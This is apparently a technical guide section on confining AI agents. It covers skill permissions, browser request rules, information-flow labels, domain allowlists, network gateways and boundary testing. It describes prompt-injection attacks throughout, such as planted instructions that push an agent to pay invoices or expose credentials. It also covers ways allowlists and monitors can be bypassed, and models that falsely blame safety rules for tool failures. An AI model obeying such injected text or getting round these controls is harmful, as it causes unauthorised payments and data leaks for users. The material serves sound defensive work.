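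The main weakness is that the condition is a sentence in SKILL.md, so applying it depends on the agent's own model. Wu and colleagues found that the model sometimes failed to apply a condition surrounded by complicated instructions, and a manipulated model could bypass one. Splitting the scripts could give firmer protection if the runtime put only the current task's script in the sandbox, although someone would still have to choose that script reliably. The researchers didn't test this.

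Handles can narrow some grants without any judgement about what the task means. If the employee selects this month's receipts, the runtime passes `export-table` only those files. The script can't read last year's, even if its manifest lists receipts among the files it reads.

### Code that changes after approval

The hash in the pseudocode covers only the skill's own folder, so it would still match if `export-table` downloaded a newer version of a Python package or called another skill that had since changed.

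*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 549 public skills from repositories run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named every one of those files in SKILL.md, and 67 linked to something outside their own folder. A runtime that hashed only SKILL.md and the files it mentions would therefore miss at least one file in 505 of these skills.

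The ClosureBound system ties permission to everything a skill depends on (its "closure"), including instructions, files, packages, other skills, tools, models and outside services. It hashes each component and each connection between components, then combines the hashes into one value. The connections matter because a skill that could reach a package only through a sandboxed helper might later call it directly, with no change to the list of components.

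In simplified form, the rule is:

```
permit only if
    closure_hash(now) = closure_hash(approved)
    and effect(now) is within the approved effects
    and effect(now) = effect(prepared)
    and the approval is current and unused
```

For a payment, the effect includes the recipient and the amount. ClosureBound checks the conditions when it prepares the action and again immediately before the action becomes permanent. If a helper skill changed the recipient between the checks, the second check would fail. Even a legitimate update needs a new approval.

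The researchers wrote 40 test cases, 32 unsafe and eight harmless, and compared the full check with weaker ones:

| What the check covers | Unsafe cases it let through |
| --- | --- |
| The main skill's hash only | 26 of 32 |
| The whole closure, when the skill loads | 20 of 32 |
| The effect only, at the time of use | 16 of 32 |
| Closure and effect, but no second check | 8 of 32 |
| The full ClosureBound check | 0 of 32 |

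The full check also decided all eight harmless cases correctly. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases around the checks they wanted to compare, so the results are weak evidence of how often real skills would fail. They do show that checking a complete closure only once, at load time, leaves many openings. Zhu and Wang haven't released their implementation, which works on synthetic records instead of real packages and services.

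The proofs of several safety properties assume that ClosureBound finds every dependency and that every protected action passes through its monitor. These assumptions are hard to meet for skills written in ordinary prose. A web service can also change its behaviour without changing its address or published interface. If the monitor can't determine what a shell command will do, it has to refuse the command or confine it to a sandbox whose worst possible effect the user has accepted.

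A simpler arrangement would suit `export-table`. The administrator can bundle the script with the packages it needs, hash the whole bundle and pin the Python version. Since the sandbox has no network access, the script can't fetch code that the hash doesn't cover.

### Where a model's judgement enters

The four systems rely on models to very different degrees:

| System | Fixed rules | Model's judgement |
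| --- | --- | --- |
| SkillGuard | Compare the permissions a call needs with the manifest | Works out which permissions a shell command or script needs |
| SkillScope | Parse scripts and trace the order of operations | Decides whether a task needs an action, rewrites the skill and applies the conditions at run time |
| ClosureBound | Hash the closure and check the effect | None in the tested version |
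| Brown prototype | Analyse code and enforce the limits on each call | None in enforcement, though a model could write the policy |

Relying on a model is less dangerous when a sandbox also enforces a fixed limit. Suppose SkillGuard's helper model reads a script and misses that it uploads a document to the web. The upload would succeed if the script ran with the employee's full access, but in a sandbox without network access it fails and the administrator gets an error to investigate. A runtime can therefore let a model propose narrower permissions for a task while the administrator sets the outer limits.

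### Scanning before installation

The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* can find some dangerous scripts before anyone runs them. It reads a skill's instructions and code without executing either. It uses fixed rules to look for risky patterns and to trace data from untrusted sources to sensitive operations, such as shell commands. A model reviews the instructions separately, and another model call then checks each suspected problem against quoted evidence from the files.

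Gandhi and colleagues ran it on 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. It reported 59 problems, and three outside analysts confirmed 53, which came from 41 distinct weaknesses. In 21 of those weaknesses, outside content could control code or commands that the agent ran. The analysts rated 41 of the 53 problems as low severity and only one as high. None of the skills appeared to be malicious, so a check for malicious authors alone would have missed these problems.

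The analysts also reviewed 52 skills by hand and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had caught. In the ninth, a skill manager fetched text from a registry during installation, and the agent followed that text as instructions in later sessions. The reviewed skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something, so the scanner may miss a larger share of problems in other repositories.

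On a benchmark of 5,520 labelled skills, the scanner caught 95% of the malicious or suspicious ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones. It depends heavily on models. On a smaller set, the fixed rules alone caught 68% of the bad skills, while the full system caught 96%.

Static scanning has limits that a better model won't remove. The scanner can't inspect code that a script downloads at runtime, and it may miss code assembled at runtime. It traces data only through Python, JavaScript and shell scripts. The evaluation didn't include skills designed to fool the scanner.

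Scanning one skill at a time can miss a dangerous combination. The scanner found a skill that retrieves old conversations and another that posts to Slack, neither of which had raised an alarm by itself. Together they allowed text stored in an old conversation to trigger an unauthorised message. The user didn't have to approve the message and its recipient before it was posted. Because the Slack skill sent messages through the shell, requiring approval for them would have meant requiring it for other shell commands too. The researchers' solution was to replace it with a skill that posts through a separate tool and to require approval for that tool.

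The researchers replayed their attacks after making the recommended changes to all the vulnerable skills and combinations. The changes fully blocked the attack for 47 of the 55 problems and partly blocked it for six. The sandbox prevented them from testing the other two.

An administrator should therefore scan `export-table` before approving it and still confine it when it runs. The scan might find that the script inserts a seller's name into a shell command unsafely, which the author can fix before anyone exploits it through a receipt. The sandbox limits the damage from a flaw the scan missed. A clean scan is not a reason to run `pay-invoice`, which the administrator may have disabled for reasons unrelated to its code.

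### Overhead, broad access and shared interpreters

Most of the overhead comes from using models to analyse each action. SkillGuard increased token use by about 25% on average. Mean running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds in Codex, which tended to look for another plan after a refusal. In Claude Code, which tended to stop after a refusal, it fell from 338 to 193 seconds.

Fixed checks can use much less computing time. ClosureBound took a median of 0.12 milliseconds to make a full decision, excluding the time spent finding packages, reading files and contacting services. Starting a new process for each script usually takes a fraction of a second, which an employee would hardly notice while waiting for a model. SkillScope used about 47,000 tokens per skill, but a marketplace or company could run it once for each version of a skill and reuse the result.

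Scripts that need broad access are harder to confine. A skill that finds duplicate files has to read most of the disk, and a backup skill has to send files elsewhere. In a survey of public skills, Pan and colleagues placed about three quarters of the permissions that skills needed in their two riskier classes, "dangerous" and "system". Requiring confirmation for all of them would produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them.

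It often helps to separate broad file access from network access. The administrator can let the duplicate finder read widely if it has no network access and can write only a report. For shell commands that change many files, the Brown prototype keeps the changes in a temporary layer and checks them against the policy when the command ends. A backup skill needs both files and a network connection, so the administrator has to treat it as trusted software, limit it to one destination and let only a person start it.

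A runtime might save time by running every skill's scripts in one long-lived Python process, but this can undo the separation between skills. Python has no internal barrier between the scripts, so a script from one skill can read another's data or replace its functions. If `export-table` left a handle open, the next skill could use it. Each skill therefore needs its own process, started inside its own sandbox. Skills can share the interpreter's files if those files are read-only, but a shared package folder that skills can write to would let one skill change the code that another imports.

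Running skills in separate processes doesn't stop them from exchanging data through a shared folder. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that stores credentials in a shared cache and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from the same cache. Each does what its author intended, but together they can publish the user's credentials. If the runtime gave the debugging skill handles only for the log files the user had chosen, it couldn't read the stored credentials.

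## Limits enforced by the browser and the network

A sandbox around a skill's scripts doesn't confine the agent's browser, so an agent with `pay-invoice` disabled can still click the payment button on the supplier portal. The dispatcher allows this because `click` is an ordinary browser tool that the agent needs for almost every task. A rule against payments has to apply in the browser or on the network, where a payment looks different from other clicks.

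### One tool, many effects

A tool such as `send_email` does much the same thing every time, so an administrator can sensibly allow or deny it. Depending on the page, `click` might open a receipt, delete one or pay a supplier, but the dispatcher receives only the tool name and a tag such as `ref_2`.

People write policies about payments and deletions, but the program has to enforce them on clicks and keystrokes. Security researchers call this mismatch a semantic gap. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that permits clicks at one pair of screen coordinates. The rule is useless because what appears there changes with the website, its current state and the screen's resolution.

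Grouping the tools into categories doesn't help much. agent-browser's *Security* describes a command-line program that lets agents operate a browser. The program's policy file can allow or deny 14 categories of action. Denying `download` or `upload` blocks roughly what the name suggests. Denying `click` stops payments made by clicking, but it also stops most of the agent's useful work.

Blocking one route to a page leaves the others open. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent's navigation tool from opening a site, the agent ran a web search and clicked the result.

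### The same-origin policy

Browsers already enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data that belongs to another. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read the bank account open in the next. An origin has three parts: the scheme (such as `https`), the host name and the port number. The browser compares all three. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of data that belongs to `http`, `www.example.com`, port 80.

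| Scheme | Host | Port | Can its scripts read the data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `http` | `www.example.com` | 80 | Yes, whatever the page's path |
| `https` | `www.example.com` | 443 | No |
| `http` | `example.com` | 80 | No |
| `http` | `www.example.com` | 8080 | No |

The same-origin policy has never stopped people from moving data between sites themselves. An employee may copy an amount from a receipt and paste it into the expenses system, because that is the employee's choice. A browser agent reads and types as the user does, so the browser lets it do the same. Text the agent reads on one site stays in its context when it moves to the next, and it can type that text into any form it can reach.

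A browser agent can move content between sites that the browser keeps separate, even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds a second site in a frame. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box, and the agent includes content from the embedded site, which the outer page's scripts could not have read. With prompt injection, an attacker uses text on a page instead of a script. Wang and colleagues tested five browser agents and six models on made-up pages and found violations both with and without prompt injection.

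Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven products in January and February 2026. They demonstrated a complete theft of data across origins in ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode. They found that the same attack would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet if a prompt injection succeeded. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less and had stronger security. They conclude that the same-origin policy in the more capable products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

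The products did not compare where the agent's text came from with where the agent was about to write it. Wang and colleagues added this check to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and copies those labels to whatever the agent writes from it. If a label differs from the destination's origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. It reduced violations in their benchmark to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

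The expenses agent's whole job, though, is to copy amounts from receipt pages into the expenses system, so SOPGuard would prompt the employee about every claim. This risks the same fatigue as other frequent prompts.

### CELLMATE's rules for requests

Meng and colleagues' system, CELLMATE, closes the semantic gap by checking the browser's requests instead of its clicks. An agent can change something on a website's server only when the browser sends the server a request, usually over HTTP. These requests have much clearer meanings than clicks. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one particular request always means "add an SSH key to this account".

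Someone first has to write down what the messages mean. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions. Policies then allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. A sitemap and policy for the supplier portal might contain:

| Request | Action | Policy for the expenses agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GET `/invoices/*` | ViewInvoice | Allow |
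| GET `/invoices/*/file` | DownloadInvoice | Allow |
| POST `/payments` | PayInvoice | Deny |

The payment now fails whether the agent clicks a button, presses Enter or reaches the form through a forgotten link. The rules apply only to the browser session the agent controls, so the employee can still pay an invoice from another session.

Rules with conditions need extra mechanisms. Suppose a rule lets the agent place an Amazon order of up to $50. The request that places the order doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, and that page is gone by the time the browser sends the request. CELLMATE therefore monitors the total while the page is open and saves the latest value. It also slows the agent down so that each action finishes before the next begins. Otherwise, the agent could change a quantity and check out before the displayed total updated. Because a limit of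 $50 per order would still permit two orders of $49, CELLMATE can also count orders.

In a separate step, a language model reads the user's request and predicts which websites the task needs. For each site, it then picks the smallest sufficient set of policies from a library written in advance by the site's developers, an administrator or another trusted party. It doesn't read any web pages during this step, so text on a page can't influence the choice. The user reviews the selection, which stays fixed until the user changes it. If the request doesn't name a website, CELLMATE grants nothing.

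Meng and colleagues tested the selection step with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all now several releases old. The models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, across models and types of website. They were less reliable at filling in limits such as a maximum price, doing so correctly on 81% to 97% of shopping tasks. Some mistakes granted too much, and others left out a permission the task needed. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart.

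To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted harmful actions on GitLab, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, while the active policy allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load with CELLMATE, depending on the size of the sitemap, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

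The test covered only actions that the policy forbade. If the policy allows comments on issues, CELLMATE doesn't check what a comment contains, so a manipulated agent could post private data in one. CELLMATE also doesn't cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates.

A larger difficulty is that websites would have to publish sitemaps and keep them current. Meng and colleagues built one by hand for 51 GitLab operations and compare the effort to writing documentation for programmers. A company could do this for its own expenses system, but it might wait a long time for a supplier to do the same. The researchers write that CELLMATE falls back to the protection that existed before where a sitemap is incomplete, so a request to a payment address missing from the sitemap would presumably go through. An administrator who wants the system to fail closed would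 have to refuse every request to the portal that the sitemap doesn't list, and accept that some pages will break.

### SPIDES and the flow of information

CELLMATE checks whether a request is permitted but doesn't track why the agent made it. If the employee may submit expense claims through the agent, CELLMATE allows a request to submit one even when the amount came from a sentence on a stranger's receipt page. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks what influenced a request.

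SPIDES, published in October 2026, gives each piece of a page two labels. The integrity label records whether the text is trusted, and the readers label lists who may receive it, which can be everyone or only the user and certain websites. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and those sites label their own content. A shop might mark its prices as trusted and its customer reviews as untrusted. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

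The agent's model doesn't receive untrusted or private text at first. It receives a placeholder such as `[var_2]`, which it can use in three ways:

- put the placeholder in a form, where the runtime fills in the real value
- send it to a second model that has no tools, for example to extract a total, and get back another placeholder
- ask to see the text, after which SPIDES treats the agent's whole context as untrusted, private or both

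The labels on the context can only become stricter. Before each browser action, SPIDES applies fixed rules based on two conditions:

```
trusted action:   neither the context nor the arguments
                  contain untrusted text
permitted flow:   the target site is among the readers of
                  both the context and the arguments

read the page                            always permitted
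click, navigate or submit, trusted site  needs trusted action
the same on an untrusted site            needs either condition
fill in a form without submitting        needs either condition
run arbitrary code in the page           never automatic
```

If an action doesn't meet its condition, SPIDES asks the user. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because SPIDES assumes the user has accounts there, so a click could spend money or delete data.

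In the expenses example, the agent can copy a receipt's total into the claim form without seeing it. But if the model reads the receipt, perhaps to check whether a lunch counts as travel, its context becomes untrusted. From then on, the employee must approve each click in the expenses system or the supplier portal. An instruction to pay an invoice can therefore reach the model only when the model already needs approval to pay.

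To test the system, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In most attacks, once attacker-controlled text reached the model, the researchers assumed the injection had worked and replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's. The success rates below therefore measure how well each defence contains a manipulated model, not how often injections manipulate these models.

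| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SOPGuard | Attacks, SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 73% | 0% |

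Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES avoided some refusals. The provider's safety filters blocked some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that text from the main model.

Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong boundary for agents, and two of their cases illustrate this. In a harmless one, the agent had to look up a product from a deals site on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs because the product's name crossed origins, while SPIDES required no approval in 21 of them. In an attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to put the user's recovery email address in their public profile. The message and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard did not require approval, and the disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped every attempt because the message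 had made the context untrusted and saving the profile required a click on a trusted site.

SPIDES was also compared with UCM, which hides user-written text from the agent but lets a second model pass back short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. UCM blocked every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that relied on false data still succeeded, depending on the model.

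These results depend heavily on the labels. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any text without a label as trusted and public. If the expenses system's developers forgot to label a comments box, SPIDES would treat a stranger's comment like the company's own text. This default reduces the work of labelling, but it fails open. An administrator could leave a site off the trusted list until its developers had labelled it, but SPIDES would then apply its weaker rules for untrusted sites, which assume that the user has no account there.

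Users also get more questions from SPIDES than from SOPGuard, an average of 1.84 per completed task compared with 0.22. The researchers assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment fell far short of that. The estimated model cost roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

### Chrome's controls

Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, carries out tasks such as booking a table or collecting receipts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the defences Google has built into the browser for this feature.

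The planning model reads web pages and proposes an action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action without the page's unfiltered text, so an attacker can't use that text to give it instructions directly. After a veto, the planner tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

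Chrome also limits which sites a task can involve. In the full design, each task has one set of origins the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. If a framed advertisement comes from an origin outside these sets, the browser never sends its text to the model. Before the agent can visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the set where the agent could both read and act.

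Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm certain steps or take them over. These controls differ in how much they depend on a model:

| Control | What decides |
| --- | --- |
| Asking before the agent opens banking or medical sites | A fixed list of sites |
| Limiting addresses the model writes to known public ones | A fixed check |
| Signing in with a saved password | The user's permission; the model never receives the password |
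| Keeping the agent to the task's origins | A model picks the origins, then the browser enforces the limit |
| Vetoing an action | A model |
| Pausing before a purchase or message | Fixed and model-based checks together |
| Stopping actions after detecting prompt injection on a page | A model |

In Parker's account, only the top two rows are fully deterministic. Limiting the origins is useful but only partly deterministic. A manipulated planner can't reach a site outside the allowed set, but the set is only as good as the model's judgement of what the task needs.

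Auto browse had launched by April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Google was adjusting the defences in response to real use. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic, the origin limits and human approval for high-stakes steps as parts of the product, but didn't distinguish between the two sets of origins. Google's advice to users, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, is more cautious. It calls the feature experimental and warns that the safeguards don't guarantee protection and that the agent might complete a purchase without permission. It says only that Chrome "aims" to request confirmation before sending a message.

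The critic compares actions with what the user wants, which isn't always what the administrator allows. If the employee tells the agent to pay a supplier, the critic will probably approve the payment even though the administrator has disabled `pay-invoice`, so the administrator needs a separate rule for the portal. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that allow or block particular sites for auto browse. It also says auto browse isn't available to managed users, but Berschadski writes about employees using it, so administrators should check the current release notes before relying on these policies.

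### Lists of permitted websites

A domain allowlist is much simpler than a sitemap or a system of labels. The expenses agent might be allowed to open only the expenses system, the supplier portal, webmail and the sites that host its receipts. The list can't let the agent view an invoice while blocking it from paying, but it can stop the agent from sending data to sites that aren't on the list, if it covers every way a browser can contact them.

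Checking the address the agent asks to open isn't enough, because a permitted site can redirect the browser somewhere else, and a page can load images, scripts and frames from other sites without the agent doing anything. Even a request for an image can send data out, because the image's address can contain text.

Playwright MCP gives agents tools for controlling a browser through Playwright, a widely used browser automation program. Its settings include lists of allowed and blocked origins. Playwright's *Configuration* warns that these lists don't affect redirects and are "not a security boundary", only a convenience for catching accidents. An administrator who saw only `--allowed-origins` in a configuration file would probably expect much more protection from it.

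agent-browser covers far more traffic. When its allowlist is on, it blocks pages, embedded resources and several kinds of background connection to any domain not on the list. It disables WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, because that traffic would bypass the filter. Blocking embedded resources has a cost. Most websites load fonts, styles or scripts from other companies' servers, so the administrator has to list those too or the pages break. Each addition is another place that data could go.

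The allowlist is off by default, as are agent-browser's other limits on navigation and actions. Once it is on, it mostly fails closed. agent-browser rejects an empty list with an error, and a configuration file that sets the list to null won't load. If the program crashes, the list still applies after a restart. A missing or invalid action policy blocks every command except one that shuts the program down. However, an empty `allow` list in that policy falls back to the policy's default, and if the default is "allow", this permits everything that the policy doesn't deny.

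The allowlist also can't be used with a saved Chrome profile or a browser that is already running, because pages might have started connections before the filter was in place. The expenses agent works in the employee's own signed-in browser, so its administrator would have to choose between using that browser and using the allowlist.

ZeptoClaw, a small personal assistant that runs agent-browser as its browser tool, adds checks that are on by default. Before opening an address, it rejects anything it can't parse, anything that isn't a web address, and any host on the local machine or a private network. It also looks up the host's IP address, in case a public-looking name leads to a private machine. After the page loads, it gets the page's final address from the browser. If it can't parse that address or the host is blocked, it closes the browser and returns an error.

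| | agent-browser's allowlist | ZeptoClaw's own checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Off | On |
| Sites permitted | Only those listed | Any public site |
| Redirects | Blocks requests to unlisted domains | Checks the final address after loading |
| Embedded resources | Covered | Not covered |
| Bad input | Rejects an empty or unusable list | Refuses an address it can't parse |

ZeptoClaw's checks would keep the agent away from the company's internal servers but not from a stranger's public website. They also accept an empty final address, though treating it as a failure would be safer. ZeptoClaw repeats the final check after commands that its developers have listed as able to change the page, such as `click` and `back`. The code includes a reminder to extend this list when adding a command, but checking after every command would make the list unnecessary.

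### Reading an address the way the browser does

A domain check can also fail because it reads an address differently from the browser. A web address may contain a user name and password before the host name. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), Browser Use, a popular library for building browser agents, mishandled this part of the address when checking pages against the list of allowed domains. The check could therefore approve an address that led to a host outside the list.

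Snyk's *Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions* (2025) traces the flaw to the function that decided whether an address was allowed. The function should have based its decision on the host the browser would contact. Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw in May 2025.

This is the same problem as an approval tool and a runtime that parse one manifest differently. User names are only one source of disagreement, because browsers also tidy up addresses before using them, for example by changing the host name to lower case and removing stray line breaks. A developer who searches the text for a permitted domain has to anticipate every such rule. It's safer to use a parser that follows the browser's own standard and compare only its output:

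```
open_page(text):
    address = parse(text)           # by the browser's rules
    if address is invalid:          refuse
    if address.scheme != "https":   refuse
    if address has a user name:     refuse
    if address.host not in allowed: refuse
    browser.open(address)           # the parsed form, not the text
```

The last line matters because the browser, if given the original text, would parse the address again and might get a different result. The runtime has to apply the same checks to each redirect before the browser follows it. ZeptoClaw checks the final address only after the browser has sent the request and any data in it.

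The best place for these checks is inside the browser, where only one parser is involved. In its *Connection Allowlists origin trial*, Google is testing a feature of this kind, which lets a website's developers list the destinations their own pages may contact. Chrome applies the list to navigation, redirects, background requests and WebRTC. The developers of the expenses system could use it to keep a compromised script from sending claims to unlisted destinations, but it wouldn't limit where the agent goes from other sites.

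### Tools that web pages offer

Websites may soon offer tools to agents directly. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a page describe functions such as `checkout` or `filter_results` to a visiting agent, either in JavaScript or by annotating its forms. The agent can then call a function instead of working out which buttons to press.

The proposal is still at an early stage. Google (2026) has offered it since Chrome 149 as an origin trial, which lets participating websites test a feature before it becomes standard. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* describes the specification as in incubation and awaiting review by the W3C, the web's main standards body. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group calls it a draft community report and urges people to comment before the design becomes effectively permanent.

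On an honest website, WebMCP narrows the semantic gap because a call to `checkout` is more informative than a click on `ref_2`. But the page supplies the function's name, description and code, so a hostile page could name a function `save_receipt` and have it do something else. The description also adds to the untrusted text that reaches the model.

A runtime should treat every tool from a page as unlisted until someone approves it. The agent discovers these tools only when it visits the page, so no administrator can have considered them all in advance. Suppose a supplier portal offers a tool named `pay-invoice`. The runtime should register it under the portal's origin, to keep the model from calling it in place of the company's own `pay-invoice` skill and to keep an allow rule for that skill from matching it. An approval should cover the origin, the tool's name and its exact description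 and schema. If the page changes the name, description or schema, or the browser moves to another site, the approval no longer applies.

By default, Chrome lets a page and its same-origin frames register tools, but a frame from another origin can't unless the page grants permission. An advertisement loaded from another origin therefore can't add tools to a receipt page without that permission. This setting controls who may offer a tool, and the runtime still has to decide whether the agent may call it.

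Sites can also mark a tool as sensitive so that the agent uses it carefully. Google provides a sample extension that always trusts these marks, to show developers what they do. A real runtime can safely add a confirmation because of a mark, but it shouldn't skip a confirmation because a page has marked its own tool as harmless.

### A gateway outside the agent

All the browser controls above run on the same machine as the agent, so a script that escapes its sandbox, or an agent with a general command line, might change the browser's settings or contact a server without using the browser. A network gateway is a separate program, preferably on another machine, that forwards permitted traffic and drops everything else. The agent can't reconfigure it, and it applies to the skills' scripts as well as the browser. agent-browser recommends adding such a control because its own allowlist isn't a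 firewall.

The gateway can enforce these limits only if it is the agent's only route to the network. A firewall must block every other connection from the agent's machine, including WebRTC and direct DNS lookups. Setting a proxy in the browser isn't enough, because other programs can ignore that setting. If the gateway can't load its rules, it should forward nothing.

A gateway has less information about each request than the browser does. Meng and colleagues describe network-level blocking as authoritative but coarse. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway can usually identify the host but not the page or the form. It can keep the agent off a stranger's website but can't distinguish viewing an invoice from paying it. If a company installed the gateway's certificate on the agent's machine, the gateway could decrypt the traffic and apply rules like CELLMATE's. It would also handle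 every password and login cookie the agent uses, which would make it a valuable target. It still couldn't read values that appear only on the page, such as Amazon's checkout total.

The three kinds of check stop different attempts:

| Attempt | Dispatcher | Request rules in the browser | Gateway without decryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model requests `pay-invoice` | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached |
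| The model clicks the portal's payment button | Permits | Refuse | Permits |
| A permitted page redirects to a stranger's site | Not involved | Refuse | Refuses |
| A skill's script contacts a server directly | Not involved | Not involved | Refuses |

The gateway must also be able to distinguish the agent's traffic from the employee's. It can't apply a stricter list to the agent while the two share a browser, so the agent should have its own browser on a separate virtual machine or in a container with its own network address.

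A separate browser also allows separate logins. Berschadski writes that Chrome's business edition extends an employee's access rules to the agent, so the agent can't open anything the employee can't. The agent can still do everything the employee can, including paying suppliers. If the portal supports it, the administrator can give the agent an account that can view invoices but not pay them. The portal's server then refuses any payment from that account, even if every check on the company's side has failed.

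## Testing that the boundary holds

Any check the administrator places in the dispatcher, the sandbox, the browser or the network may have a gap that ordinary use never reveals. Asking the agent to run `pay-invoice` may not reveal it either, because if the model declines, the developer sees how the model responds but learns almost nothing about whether the runtime would have blocked the skill.

### Three hundred refusals

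Suppose a developer plants an instruction to pay an invoice on some test pages, runs the agent 300 times and sees no call to `pay-invoice`. If the model makes the call with probability p on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 1%, or about 100 unauthorised calls in 10,000 independent ones. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs with no unauthorised calls.

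Even then, the calculation assumes that the test pages resemble the pages the agent will visit. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. Czapla found that a single exclamation mark could change whether a model made an unauthorised call.

A larger problem is that the 300 runs never tested the dispatcher. If the model didn't request `pay-invoice`, the dispatcher had nothing to refuse, and a runtime with no status check would have produced the same result.

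The model's own explanation is poor evidence too. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) looked for cases in which a model wrongly attributes a tool failure to a safety rule. The researchers gave four models 30 harmless office requests and silently replaced the tools' results with empty or incomplete ones. If a model responds by citing a policy, the transcript contains a refusal even though no check blocked the request.

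### Replacing the model

The developer can test the dispatcher directly by replacing the model with a scripted stand-in that submits forbidden requests, much as Xia and colleagues did with Deep Agents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a stand-in that returns preset responses through the model's usual interface, so the developer can repeat a failed test exactly.

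*Approve What, Exactly?* tests nine agent runtimes this way, including LangGraph, Google's ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK, each in an isolated environment with a stand-in for the model. The tests check whether a person's approval can be reused for the same call, for a different call, and after the saved session is rolled back to an earlier point. A runtime that recorded an approval as used but ran the call twice after a rollback got only partial credit.

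*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes 13 experiments on fixed versions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, run partly to find out whether code or only text in the prompt enforces each boundary. Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet and had up to three stages, in which the agent wrote a file, resumed the session and read the file back. The researchers then inspected the container's processes, files and saved session data instead of trusting the agent's answer. They tested each permission mode separately, which would catch a rule that works only in the default mode.

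### Eighteen cases

The expenses agent has three skills that must not currently run, and a request for one could arrive by at least six routes. The table shows what the test program does in each of the 18 cases.

| Route | Inactive: `export-table` | Unlisted: `coupon-finder` | Disabled: `pay-invoice` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct call | Request it before loading it | Request it by its exact name | Request it while an old allow rule still names it |
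| General script runner | Pass its name to the runner before loading it | Pass its name to the runner | Pass its alias to the runner |
| Shell | Unload it, then start its script by path | Start its script by path | Disable it mid-session, then start its script by path |
| Subagent | Load it in the parent, request it in the subagent | Request it from a subagent with no tool list of its own | Disable it while the subagent is running, then request it |
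| Scheduled task | Request it when the task fires, without loading it | Name it in the task | Disable it after scheduling the task |
| Resumed session | Reopen a session that records an earlier load | Reopen a session that records a successful call | Disable it while a call awaits approval, then resume |

Every case should end the same way:

- The script doesn't start, and no file, account or website changes.
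- The caller receives a refusal that makes clear that nothing ran.
- The log contains an entry with the skill, the source of the request and the reason.

The form of the refusal depends on how the agent tries to run the skill. In the three shell tests, the sandbox should return "no such file". If the agent has no shell, those tests should return "no such tool" instead, and the developer should keep them in case someone adds a shell later. Nobody is watching when a scheduled task runs, so if it fails, the runtime has to notify the employee afterward.

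The developer can check for side effects safely by replacing each skill's script with one that only creates a marker file, and the supplier portal with a fake server that counts payments. If the marker file appears, the test fails, even if the runtime also returned a correct refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) shows why tests should examine the final state. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, 78% of the observed failures silently left the database in the wrong state.

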